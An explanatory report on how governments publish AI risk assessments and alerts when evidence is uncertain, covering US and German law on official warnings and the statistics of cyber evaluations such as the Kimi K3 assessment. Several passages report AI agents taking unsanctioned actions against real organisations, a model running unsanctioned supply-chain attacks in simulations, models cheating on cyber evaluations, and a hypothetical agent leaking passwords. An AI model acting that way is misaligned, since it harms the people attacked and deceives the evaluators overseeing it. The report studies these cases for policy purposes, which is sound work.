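# How governments should publish AI risk assessments and alerts when evidence is uncertain

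## What governments publish about AI risk, and why the evidence is uncertain

An official AI risk assessment is a government body's published judgement, with reasons, of how dangerous an AI model or class of models is. The practice is new, and the UK's AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024. Most assessments since then concern models that could help people break into computer systems or make biological and chemical weapons and, increasingly, models that act in ways their operators did not authorise. Ministers, security agencies, companies and the public all read these assessments, which often appear within days or weeks of a model's release and are usually written by people who know less than they would like.

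### The publishers and their powers

Four publishers matter most, and they differ in what they can compel. The International AI Safety Report has no powers. It grew out of governments' AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the text, which makes no policy recommendations. Staff of the UK's institute share the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, so the report is not wholly separate from the national bodies.

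The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. That access depends on the developers' consent. AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, as "voluntary collaborations". AISI can test, publish and advise, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

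Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, with new priorities, according to SSTI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its best-known assessments carry the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's remit is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks"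 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

In May 2026 NIST announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The public does not necessarily see the results. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of the UK's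 AI Security Institute.

A second American channel, set up by Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, is a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials set a classified threshold, models that meet it become "covered frontier models", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners receive the model. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance, but according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, companies will probably find it hard to refuse in practice.

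Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Article 101 also allows it to fine developers. The Commission's AI Office oversees the Act's rules on these models. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name, gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement begins. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. According to the Commission, the experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, with at most three nationals of any one country, and one of their main tasks is to warn the office about systemic risks. The panel can do this through a formal notice, which the Act calls a qualified alert, but only the Commission can act on the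 warning.

### Three kinds of publication

A broad risk assessment surveys what research has established about a whole class of models, for people who write laws and set budgets. It takes about a year to produce. The standard example is the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Planning began in February 2025, the writers used evidence published before December 2025, and the report came out on 3 February 2026. Shorter Key Updates fill some of the gap between editions.

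An evaluation of a single AI model has a narrower purpose, which is to help readers decide whether to use that model, defend against it or restrict it. It is a set of tests that measure what the model can do or how it behaves, and a government team may have days or weeks to run them. For instance, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) placed a Chinese model behind the leading American ones at cyberattack tasks.

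An alert is a short official notice that a danger may exist, usually with advice on what to do. It is for people who can still protect themselves, so it has to go out within hours or days. There are few clear examples for AI so far. AISI's closest example is an incident report from 2026, in which it disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI also described what it was doing in response.

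In practice, these kinds of publication overlap. On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. The evaluation is formally a test result about one model, but a company that had just given the model access to its systems would reasonably read it as an alert and look in it for advice.

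### Where the uncertainty comes from

Nobody can directly measure how much harm a model will do next year, so testers measure a proxy. DualChem, for example, is a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the American center. Models answer about half of the questions correctly and the best reach roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These scores don't show whether a novice using one of these models could produce a dangerous substance, which also depends on materials, equipment, manual skill and time. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of such material barriers remains hard to judge.

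Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem called the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate a model's ability because real tasks are messier, but they can also understate it. Results depend partly on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and computing budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the test failed to bring out its ability, and a high score may be the result of cheating.

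Even a sound test result soon goes out of date, because developers keep refining models after the initial training and giving them more computing power to work with. The version tested may also differ from the one the public gets. Developers often supply the American center with models whose safeguards they have reduced, which helps testers find the limits of a capability but is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could extract. Comparisons between models also go out of date. AISI estimated in 2026 that two recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

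Broad assessments have the same problem. The February 2026 report stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On 9 October, the EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The report's statement may be compatible with such incidents, since its definition is strict. But an official who relied on that statement in October would have been using evidence at least ten months old.

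Developers hold much of the relevant evidence. They know how they trained the model, what their own tests found and how customers use it, and they have commercial reasons to keep this private. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the international report's finding that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor for emerging risks. An agency that depends on voluntary access is in an awkward position, because developers could decline to cooperate next time. The EU's power to demand documents eases this problem, at least in theory.

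Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence robust for harms such as AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence for risks from future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The absence of a catastrophe so far is less reassuring than it looks. If each release of a leading model has the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of *n* releases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3% and *n* is 100. A hundred releases without a catastrophe would therefore rule out, at the usual 95% standard, only probabilities above about 3% per release. At 3%, there would be an even chance of a catastrophe within 23 releases. The record is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because each new model is more capable than the models already released.

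In 2025, several AI developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such findings are common in this field but awkward to publish. "We cannot rule it out" is true of many things, and readers may take it either as a warning or as a sign that there is little to worry about.

### Accuracy, objectivity and timeliness

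Any official statement on such evidence has to meet three standards. It is accurate if its claims match what the evidence supports. It is objective if the choice of tests, comparisons and words does not depend on whom the result helps. It is timely if it is published while readers can still act on it.

Suppose a foreign company releases an open-weight model on a Monday. By Friday, a government institute has tested it on 20 hacking tasks, and the model has completed six. Publishing that day would be timely, since companies are already downloading the model, but the results might not be accurate. The success rate is 30%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, and a larger computing budget might raise the score. The assessment would also be less objective if the institute ranked the model below a domestic one that it had spent three months learning to get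 the best from, because the ranking would partly measure the testers' practice. Three more weeks would fix much of this, but by then the model would be on thousands of machines and nobody could recall it.

The institute can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alert about a danger that turns out not to exist. A missed warning is a failure to issue an alert about a real danger in time.

Neither is quite the same as an inaccurate statement. If an agency says, on good grounds, that a danger has a one-in-five chance of being real, then four in five such alerts will be false alarms, even though all of them were accurate. Critics who count only outcomes will miss this, and so will an agency that judges its staff by whether the danger materialised.

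### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to gather and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Their report states what researchers know as concretely as possible and marks the gaps.

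Advocates of evidence-based AI policy accept the dilemma but do not think it justifies inaction. They want credible evidence, meaning evidence that reflects scientific understanding rather than hype and that someone has checked. AI has no method for rating the strength of a body of evidence as settled as GRADE, the formal scheme used in medicine. They also want actionable evidence, and they stress marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as a search engine. Knowing that a model can explain how a pathogen spreads is of little use to an official if a library can provide the same information. A measured difference between people with the model and people without it would help the official decide whether to restrict the model or focus elsewhere, for example on the firms that sell biological materials.

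It is difficult to decide what counts as evidence. Health policy relies mainly on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. If officials may speak only about risks they can demonstrate, they can warn about cyberattacks, which testers can simulate, but not about an unprecedented disaster until after it has happened. The American center's focus on "demonstrable risks" is close to such a rule. It protects the center from accusations of speculation but leads to more missed warnings where evidence is weakest.

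People who want no action can also benefit from demands for proof. The same advocates point out that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubt about the harms of smoking, and that fossil fuel companies misled the public about a danger their own reports had anticipated. They want governments to produce the missing evidence by encouraging testing before release, having testers disclose how much time and access they had and who paid them, and collecting reports of incidents after release.

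An agency may still reach no conclusion. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open-weight models in 2024. In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, it declined to say whether they bring more marginal risk than benefit overall, because models were changing too fast to extrapolate. It called instead for continued monitoring and adaptable policies. That is a reasonable answer for a broad assessment, but it would be of little use to a hospital or power company that needs to know by tonight whether to disconnect an AI agent from its network.

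## What the law requires of an official warning

In both the United States and Germany, an agency may publish an urgent warning to a hospital or power company while the facts are still in doubt. Both countries limit this power but enforce the limits very differently. American agencies have long written standards on accuracy and uncertainty, but courts have refused to hear companies' claims that an agency broke them. In Germany, judges enforce the limits, though the law contains fewer rules.

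### The Information Quality Act

Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a short rider to a spending bill. Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to write guidelines on the quality of the information agencies publish, but put no standard of accuracy in the Act itself. Each agency then had to issue its own guidelines and create a way for affected people to request corrections. NIST, which houses the American center for testing AI models, has its own standards and correction procedure under the Act.

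OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) requires objectivity in both substance and presentation. The substance must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and scientific information must be produced using sound statistical and research methods. The agency must also present the information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, give its context, identify its sources as far as confidentiality allows, and disclose what might have caused errors. An AI assessment can easily meet the standard for substance but still be presented misleadingly. For example, if testers report that a model completed six of 20 hacking tasks, the figure may be correct but mislead readers who don't know that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards.

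OMB sets a stricter test for "influential" information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to repeat the analysis and get similar results. It does not have to repeat the analysis itself before publishing. OMB tolerates less imprecision in more important information.

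OMB's main reason for this rule is to let the public see how much a result depends on the agency's own choices, with catching errors second. This reasoning fits AI testing well, because choices such as how much computing the test allows can change a model's score.

Testers often have good reasons for secrecy. Developers can train models on published test questions, and the details of a cyberattack test might help attackers. OMB accepts that confidentiality can override openness, but an agency that withholds material must run and document especially rigorous checks that its results are robust. It must always disclose its data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions. A center that kept its hacking tasks secret could comply by rerunning them with different prompts and amounts of computing power and reporting how much the scores changed.

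Each agency may define "influential" to suit its own work, so NIST largely decides whether its AI assessments face the stricter test. In an archived 2013 copy of its quality standards, NIST reported that it had no forthcoming influential scientific publications to list. NIST would now find it hard to argue that a report identifying dangerous AI models for companies is not influential. In April 2019, OMB told agencies to revisit their criteria for influential information, and NIST (2019) committed to doing so.

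OMB set a further standard for analyses of risks to health, safety and the environment, which it borrowed from the 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act. As far as practicable, the agency should specify who is at risk and give a central estimate of the risk, with upper and lower bounds. It should also list each significant uncertainty, the studies that would help resolve it, and the peer-reviewed research for and against the estimate. Few AI assessments could supply a credible central estimate of harm. But agencies may adapt the standard, and an AI center could still say which users are exposed and which further tests would reduce the uncertainty.

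OMB also lets agencies temporarily waive the quality standards in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public health or homeland security, but only as far as their own guidelines permit. An agency that expects to issue AI alerts at short notice should therefore write its waiver rule in advance. OMB's 2005 bulletin on peer review likewise exempts time-sensitive health and safety information.

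### Press releases and other exceptions

The guidelines apply to information that an agency distributes to the public, but OMB excluded press releases. Under a literal reading, an agency could avoid the quality standards by announcing a danger only in a press release. The National Institutes of Health reads the exception more narrowly and exempts only press releases that announce information it has published elsewhere. That reading is better because many people will see only the press release. A new claim in a press release should meet the same standard as a claim in the full report.

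The guidelines also don't cover private warnings, such as a letter to one developer or findings shared within the government. They exempt opinions if the agency makes clear that they are someone's opinion and not its own view, but an official alert could hardly meet that condition.

If an agency publishes a company's test results in a way that suggests it agrees with them, the guidelines apply as though the results were the agency's own. They do not apply if the agency only links to the results.

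### Corrections and the courts

A company that believes an assessment is wrong can ask the agency to correct it. The agency must set a time limit for its decision and offer an appeal. OMB wants someone outside the office that published the information to decide the appeal. Agencies may reject requests made in bad faith or without justification, and they have to correct only as much as they think appropriate. They report the complaints to OMB every year.

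NIST has committed to answering requests within 120 days unless the requester agrees to a longer period. A ranking of AI models could be nearly out of date before NIST had to defend it.

Few people used the procedure in its early years. According to *The Information Quality Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, agencies received 85 substantive requests over two fiscal years and initially denied 45. Requesters appealed 28 of the denials, and agencies had rejected 13 of those appeals by the end of fiscal year 2004.

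A company that loses its appeal has so far had no further remedy under the Act. The leading case began in 2003, when the Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged statements by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that eating less sodium would lower everyone's blood pressure. They argued that this was true only of some groups, and they asked for the raw data from two studies to check. The agency treated the petition as a request for records and denied it, and the challengers sued.

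A district court dismissed the suit, and the Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal. Luttig (2006) explained in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* that Congress had told OMB to write guidelines but had given nobody a legal right to accurate information. Without such a right, the challengers had suffered no injury that a federal court could recognise, so they lacked standing to sue, and the judges did not consider whether the claim about salt was true.

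Later challengers lost as well, sometimes for other reasons. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, reviews the cases in *Information Quality Act* and describes attempts to get judicial review as "uniformly unsuccessful". The Act does not itself allow anyone to sue, so challengers have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for suing federal agencies. In *Single Stick v. Johanns* (2009), the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency's refusal to correct information was not a "final agency action", the kind of decision courts can review, because it changed nobody's rights or obligations. An appeals court upheld the outcome on other grounds. In a 2013 case brought by the Styrene Information and Research Center, the same district court held that the law leaves decisions on corrections to the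 agency's discretion.

The duties still bind NIST, since OMB oversees compliance and an official at the agency must answer for it. But the executive branch is enforcing the duties against itself, which will work least well when a misleading assessment suits the White House.

### Executive Order 14303

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It defines "Gold Standard Science" by nine qualities, including reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The order applies to everyone in federal agencies who produces, uses or communicates scientific information.

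Section 4 matters most to someone drafting an alert. When employees communicate scientific findings, they should state the degree of uncertainty. "The results are preliminary" would not be enough, because readers couldn't tell whether the agency is nearly sure or only suspicious. If a finding comes from a scientific model, employees should mention the assumptions that shaped its output. When they use science in a decision, they must document the uncertainties and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

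The same section requires employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent to what the agency is doing. The order cites the National Marine Fisheries Service, which adopted a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the resulting opinion. Another example is RCP 8.5, a climate scenario that assumes people will burn more coal by the end of the century than can be recovered, by some estimates.

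This rule is awkward for AI because some of the gravest risks are unlikely in any one case, but officials worry about them because the harm would be so large. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause 10,000 deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths, so an agency would have good reason to mention the scenario even though it probably won't happen.

The rule does not forbid an alert from including a scenario with a 1% chance of happening. The fisheries service had based its estimate on the worst case, whereas the alert would state the scenario's probability accurately. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios is also broad enough to cover it. But the order does not define "highly unlikely" or "overly precautionary", and it has no matching rule against overly reassuring scenarios. An official who fears being accused of breaking the rule will find it safer to leave the scenario out.

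The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) sets out how NIST plans to apply the order. NIST argues that its research already followed similar principles, and it has run a scientific integrity programme since 2011. It is adding all nine qualities to its directives and staff training, and promises that its scientific outputs will "clearly articulate uncertainties" as far as feasible.

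NIST plans to track, among other things, the number of agreements it has with outside bodies, the share of its peer-reviewed publications that are freely available with full data, and the number of outputs on which it asked for public comment. A center could do well on all of these measures and still publish overconfident alerts. To check for overconfidence, NIST would have to compare the confidence stated in its assessments with what later turned out to be true.

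Asking for comment has some value because people can criticize a general method before an emergency, while during one there may be no time to consult anyone about a particular alert. In November 2026, for example, the center sought comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its users.

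The order may not apply to many AI alerts. It covers actions related to national security, homeland security or foreign affairs only if the agency head decides it should. The American center concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, so the Commerce Secretary could plausibly exempt much of its work. A company also can't sue over a breach, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights. The agency handles complaints internally and corrects information under the procedures of the Information Quality Act.

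Scientists object more to the order's premises and the people who apply it than to the nine qualities. The order opens by claiming that public confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, replied in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the story was more complicated. It cited research by the Pew Charitable Trusts in which trust was lower than before the pandemic but had risen more recently.

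Who judges violations is a more serious question. Under the Federal Register text, a "senior appointee" does, meaning someone the President appointed or a non-career senior executive. The appointee may consult scientists but doesn't have to. A political appointee could therefore rule that an inconvenient risk assessment was overly precautionary and have it corrected.

In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues that the order has weakened the policies that let government scientists work independently and speak honestly. Events at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, lend this some support. The department had required a scientific integrity officer in every bureau under its own order, signed in January 2025, but paused that order while drafting a replacement. In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising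 “Gold Standard” Suppression of Science*, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) go further and accuse agencies of citing the standard to justify removing scientific information from public access.

The order also has defenders. The American Institute of Physics quotes Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, who sees it as a way to fix a scientific culture that resists change. The order's rules on stating uncertainty would improve most AI alerts. Whether the rules lead to better warnings or fewer of them depends on the appointees, and the order gives companies and scientists no way to challenge them in court.

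### The harm that publicity does

These American rules concern the quality of information. An older worry is that an official statement can punish a company before anyone has proved anything against it. The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn described this problem in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), which drew on his research for the Administrative Conference. An agency normally has to make a finding against a company before fining it, and the company can appeal. A press release takes effect at once and can cost the company more than a fine.

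The Administrative Conference responded the same year with Recommendation 73-1. It urged agencies to adopt public rules for statements that could harm a named person or business, to limit publicity about unfinished investigations, to give advance notice where practicable, and to correct their errors. It accepted that an agency may need to issue a warning early when delay would endanger public health or safety. The recommendation was not binding, but Congress has gone further for some consumer products. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission may publish about a named manufacturer.

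Nathan Cortez's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* revisited the subject in 2011. By then, agencies could publish instantly to anyone online, and old accusations remained easy to find. Cortez argued that agencies still lacked adequate standards and that courts still offered little relief.

A mistaken warning can be especially harmful to young AI companies, which may depend on one model and a few large customers. This concern carries less weight when anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies if the agency delays a warning that turns out to be right, whereas a wrongly accused developer can recover some of its sales after a correction.

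### Germany and the EU

In 1985, after diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical, was found in wine, the German federal health ministry published a list of affected wines that named the bottlers. Some bottlers complained that this violated their constitutional freedom to carry on a business. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in June 2002, in its Glykol decision.

The court held that the constitution does not protect businesses from accurate, soberly worded information that helps customers choose. To publish information about a business, the government must be carrying out one of its own tasks and acting within its powers. The information must normally be correct, but the court allowed for cases in which the government cannot yet be sure.

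In such cases the government must first investigate as carefully as circumstances allow. It should use the available sources and, where appropriate, hear the people affected. If doubt remains, it may still publish when the public has an interest in knowing about something that matters to people's decisions, such as a risk to consumers. It should then tell readers what is uncertain, so they can decide for themselves how to deal with it.

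Under this test, a warning that turns out to be wrong may still have been lawful, because judges look at what the agency knew and did at the time. The amount of checking required also depends on the time available. An hour may be enough when an attack is under way but far too little when the danger is a month away.

In 2018 the same court qualified its earlier ruling in a case about a law that required authorities to publish companies' breaches of food rules. It treated such targeted publication as a restriction on business freedom and required the legislature to limit how long the information stayed public. A German agency that names an AI developer is therefore safest if it has a clear statutory power to warn and sets a date for reviewing the notice.

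EU law gives authorities similar discretion, at least for food. In 2006 Bavarian officials named a company, Berger Wild, in public warnings about game meat that was unfit to eat. The company sued Bavaria for damages, and a Munich court asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such warnings when the food was not shown to endanger health. In *Karl Berger* (C-636/11, 2013) the Court held that it did. EU food law requires authorities to inform the public when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a health risk, but this duty does not prevent national law from allowing them to name companies when food is unfit to eat without being a health risk. Authorities must still respect professional secrecy. The judgment interprets food legislation and does not govern AI alerts, but it is an example of EU law allowing an authority to name a company without first proving a danger to health.

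### One alert under both laws

Suppose a company releases Larch, an AI agent that writes and runs software. A government agency tests it on 40 simulated office networks, and in nine of them Larch copies stored passwords to an outside server without being told to. Two days later, without having contacted the company, the agency posts a notice on its website. In the notice, the agency warns that Larch may send passwords out of users' networks, advises users to disconnect it from systems that hold passwords, and says it does not know how often this happens in ordinary use. Customers cancel their contracts. The company then points out that the agency tested a version with reduced safeguards, which the notice did not mention.

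The OMB guidelines would apply if NIST published the notice, because NIST would be giving the public its own view. The notice would probably count as influential, since NIST would be asking businesses to stop using a product. Its clearest fault is that it omits the reduced safeguards, which makes the presentation incomplete and hides an assumption behind the result. It also falls short of the executive order because it describes the result as uncertain without showing how uncertain it is. It could have reported that Larch leaked passwords in nine of 40 tests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 38%, and that ordinary users might see a lower rate.

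NIST might reply that the threat was urgent enough to waive the quality standards, and the Commerce Secretary might set the order aside on national security grounds. If neither happened, the company could request a correction, wait up to 120 days for a reply and then appeal within the agency. A court following *Salt Institute* would dismiss a claim under the Information Quality Act without considering whether the notice was fair.

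Suppose Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published the same notice under its power to issue warnings. Publishing after two days would not in itself be a problem, and the admission of doubt would count in the agency's favour. Neither the OMB guidelines nor the executive order requires an agency to hear a company before naming it, but a German judge would count the failure to contact the company against the agency. A call might have taken an hour and revealed that the tested version differed from the one on sale. Unless Larch was already leaking customers' passwords, the agency would struggle to show that it had investigated as carefully as it could.

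The company would have a real chance of getting a judge to consider that question. For example, German courts examined the grounds for the same office's 2022 warning about Kaspersky's antivirus software. Larch's developer could ask a court to stop the agency from repeating the claim, and it could seek damages, as Berger Wild did.

German law is less strict about secrecy. If the agency had called the company and disclosed the reduced safeguards, it could probably have kept its test data and code secret, because the Glykol decision does not require that outsiders be able to repeat the analysis. NIST would have to document extra robustness checks to justify withholding the same material.

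On a literal reading of OMB's exception, NIST would have no obligations to the company under the guidelines if it issued the warning only as a press release. A German court would apply the same test to a press release as to a web page.

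## Checking what the tests support

American and German law both expect official warnings to be accurate, so before publishing one, an agency has to check each sentence against the tests behind it. The joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good case for learning how to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American center, then called CAISI, published it within a week of the model's release, after running only a few tests.

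### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. According to NIST, they ran only a selective set of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers give the model a flaw, and the model tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The benchmark records how far the model gets towards a full exploit, which would let an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored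 24.4%. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in the 41 tasks, while the leading US models averaged 20.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

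Journalists drew very different conclusions from these figures. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the gap between the scores, while TechInformed led with the one complete attack. A newsletter article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, cited the absence of full exploits as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. All three reported the figures correctly, but what they wrote could still mislead a reader or a minister.

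### What ten runs can show

A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so ten runs are only a small sample of its behaviour. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For one success in ten, the exact interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A model at the bottom of that range would succeed at least once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the top would succeed at most once equally rarely. Kimi K3 may therefore complete the attack almost never or nearly half the time. Four successes in 40 runs would have narrowed the interval to about 3% to 24%.

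Comparisons between models are even less certain. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models had the same true success rate. For Kimi K3's one success in ten against seven in ten, that probability is about 0.02, which meets the usual 5% standard. Against six in ten, it is about 0.06, which narrowly misses the standard. An official who wants to say that Kimi K3 is weaker than the best models should rely on ExploitBench, where chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of none against 20.

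AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, are an even clearer example. One version completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a version from a few weeks later completed it in six of ten. This is weak evidence that the success rate rose, because two equally capable versions would differ this much by chance more than a third of the time (*p* is about 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the testers would need about 42 runs of each version. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cost of roughly $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. At that price, 84 runs would cost about $7,000, which a government can afford if the deadline leaves time for them.

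Testers can vary the number of runs they give each model. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers have to set the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the result looks right will bias the result.

Even a single success, if genuine, shows that the model can complete the attack, although it gives little evidence of how often it would. No number of failures can show that a model is unable to do something. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. On a real network, though, the first few failures might alert the defenders.

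### What the tasks stand for

If the 41 ExploitBench tasks were a random sample from a much larger collection, the model could fail all 41 and still succeed on about 8.6% of similar tasks, or nearly one in 11. That rate is the upper end of a 95% interval because, when the true success rate *p* is about 8.6%, the chance of 41 failures in a row, (1 − *p*)⁴¹, is 2.5%.

However, the tasks all come from V8, which is unusually complex and which Google defends carefully, so they are not a random sample of software flaws. The result might understate what Kimi K3 could do to a neglected program at a small firm, and no confidence interval accounts for this.

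NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a February 2026 technical report, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test ("benchmark accuracy") from the accuracy it would have on the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). Evaluators often report one number without specifying which they mean. NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

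Repeating a test reduces only one source of error. If a benchmark has *n* questions and the tester runs each *k* times, the variance of the estimate of generalized accuracy is *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*). *B* measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and *W* measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. More runs shrink only the *W* term. Suppose a model always solves half of the 41 tasks and never solves the others. Its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which only more tasks would reduce.

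This matters most for The Last Ones. Ten attempts on one simulated network provide some evidence about that network, but it is only one example of a company network. AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks.

CAISI also scores each model on a single scale of cyber ability. Most models' scores combine several benchmarks, but Kimi K3's uses only ExploitBench, so its uncertainty interval is wider. A 400-point lead multiplies the *odds* of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance (ten to one). The Decoder mistakenly described this as a tenfold increase in probability, which is impossible for any task that the weaker model solves more than 10% of the time.

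### Errors that more runs do not cure

Some errors push every run in the same direction, so repeating the test only makes the agency more confident in a wrong answer.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and the testers may have had less practice with Kimi K3 than with the American models. A token limit has the same effect, especially on a model that needs many tokens to reach an answer. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that Kimi K3 uses far more tokens than its American rivals, so the 100-million-token limit may have stopped it earlier in the attack than it would have stopped them. Scores can also be lower if the provider hosting a model runs a compressed copy or limits how much text the model can process at once.

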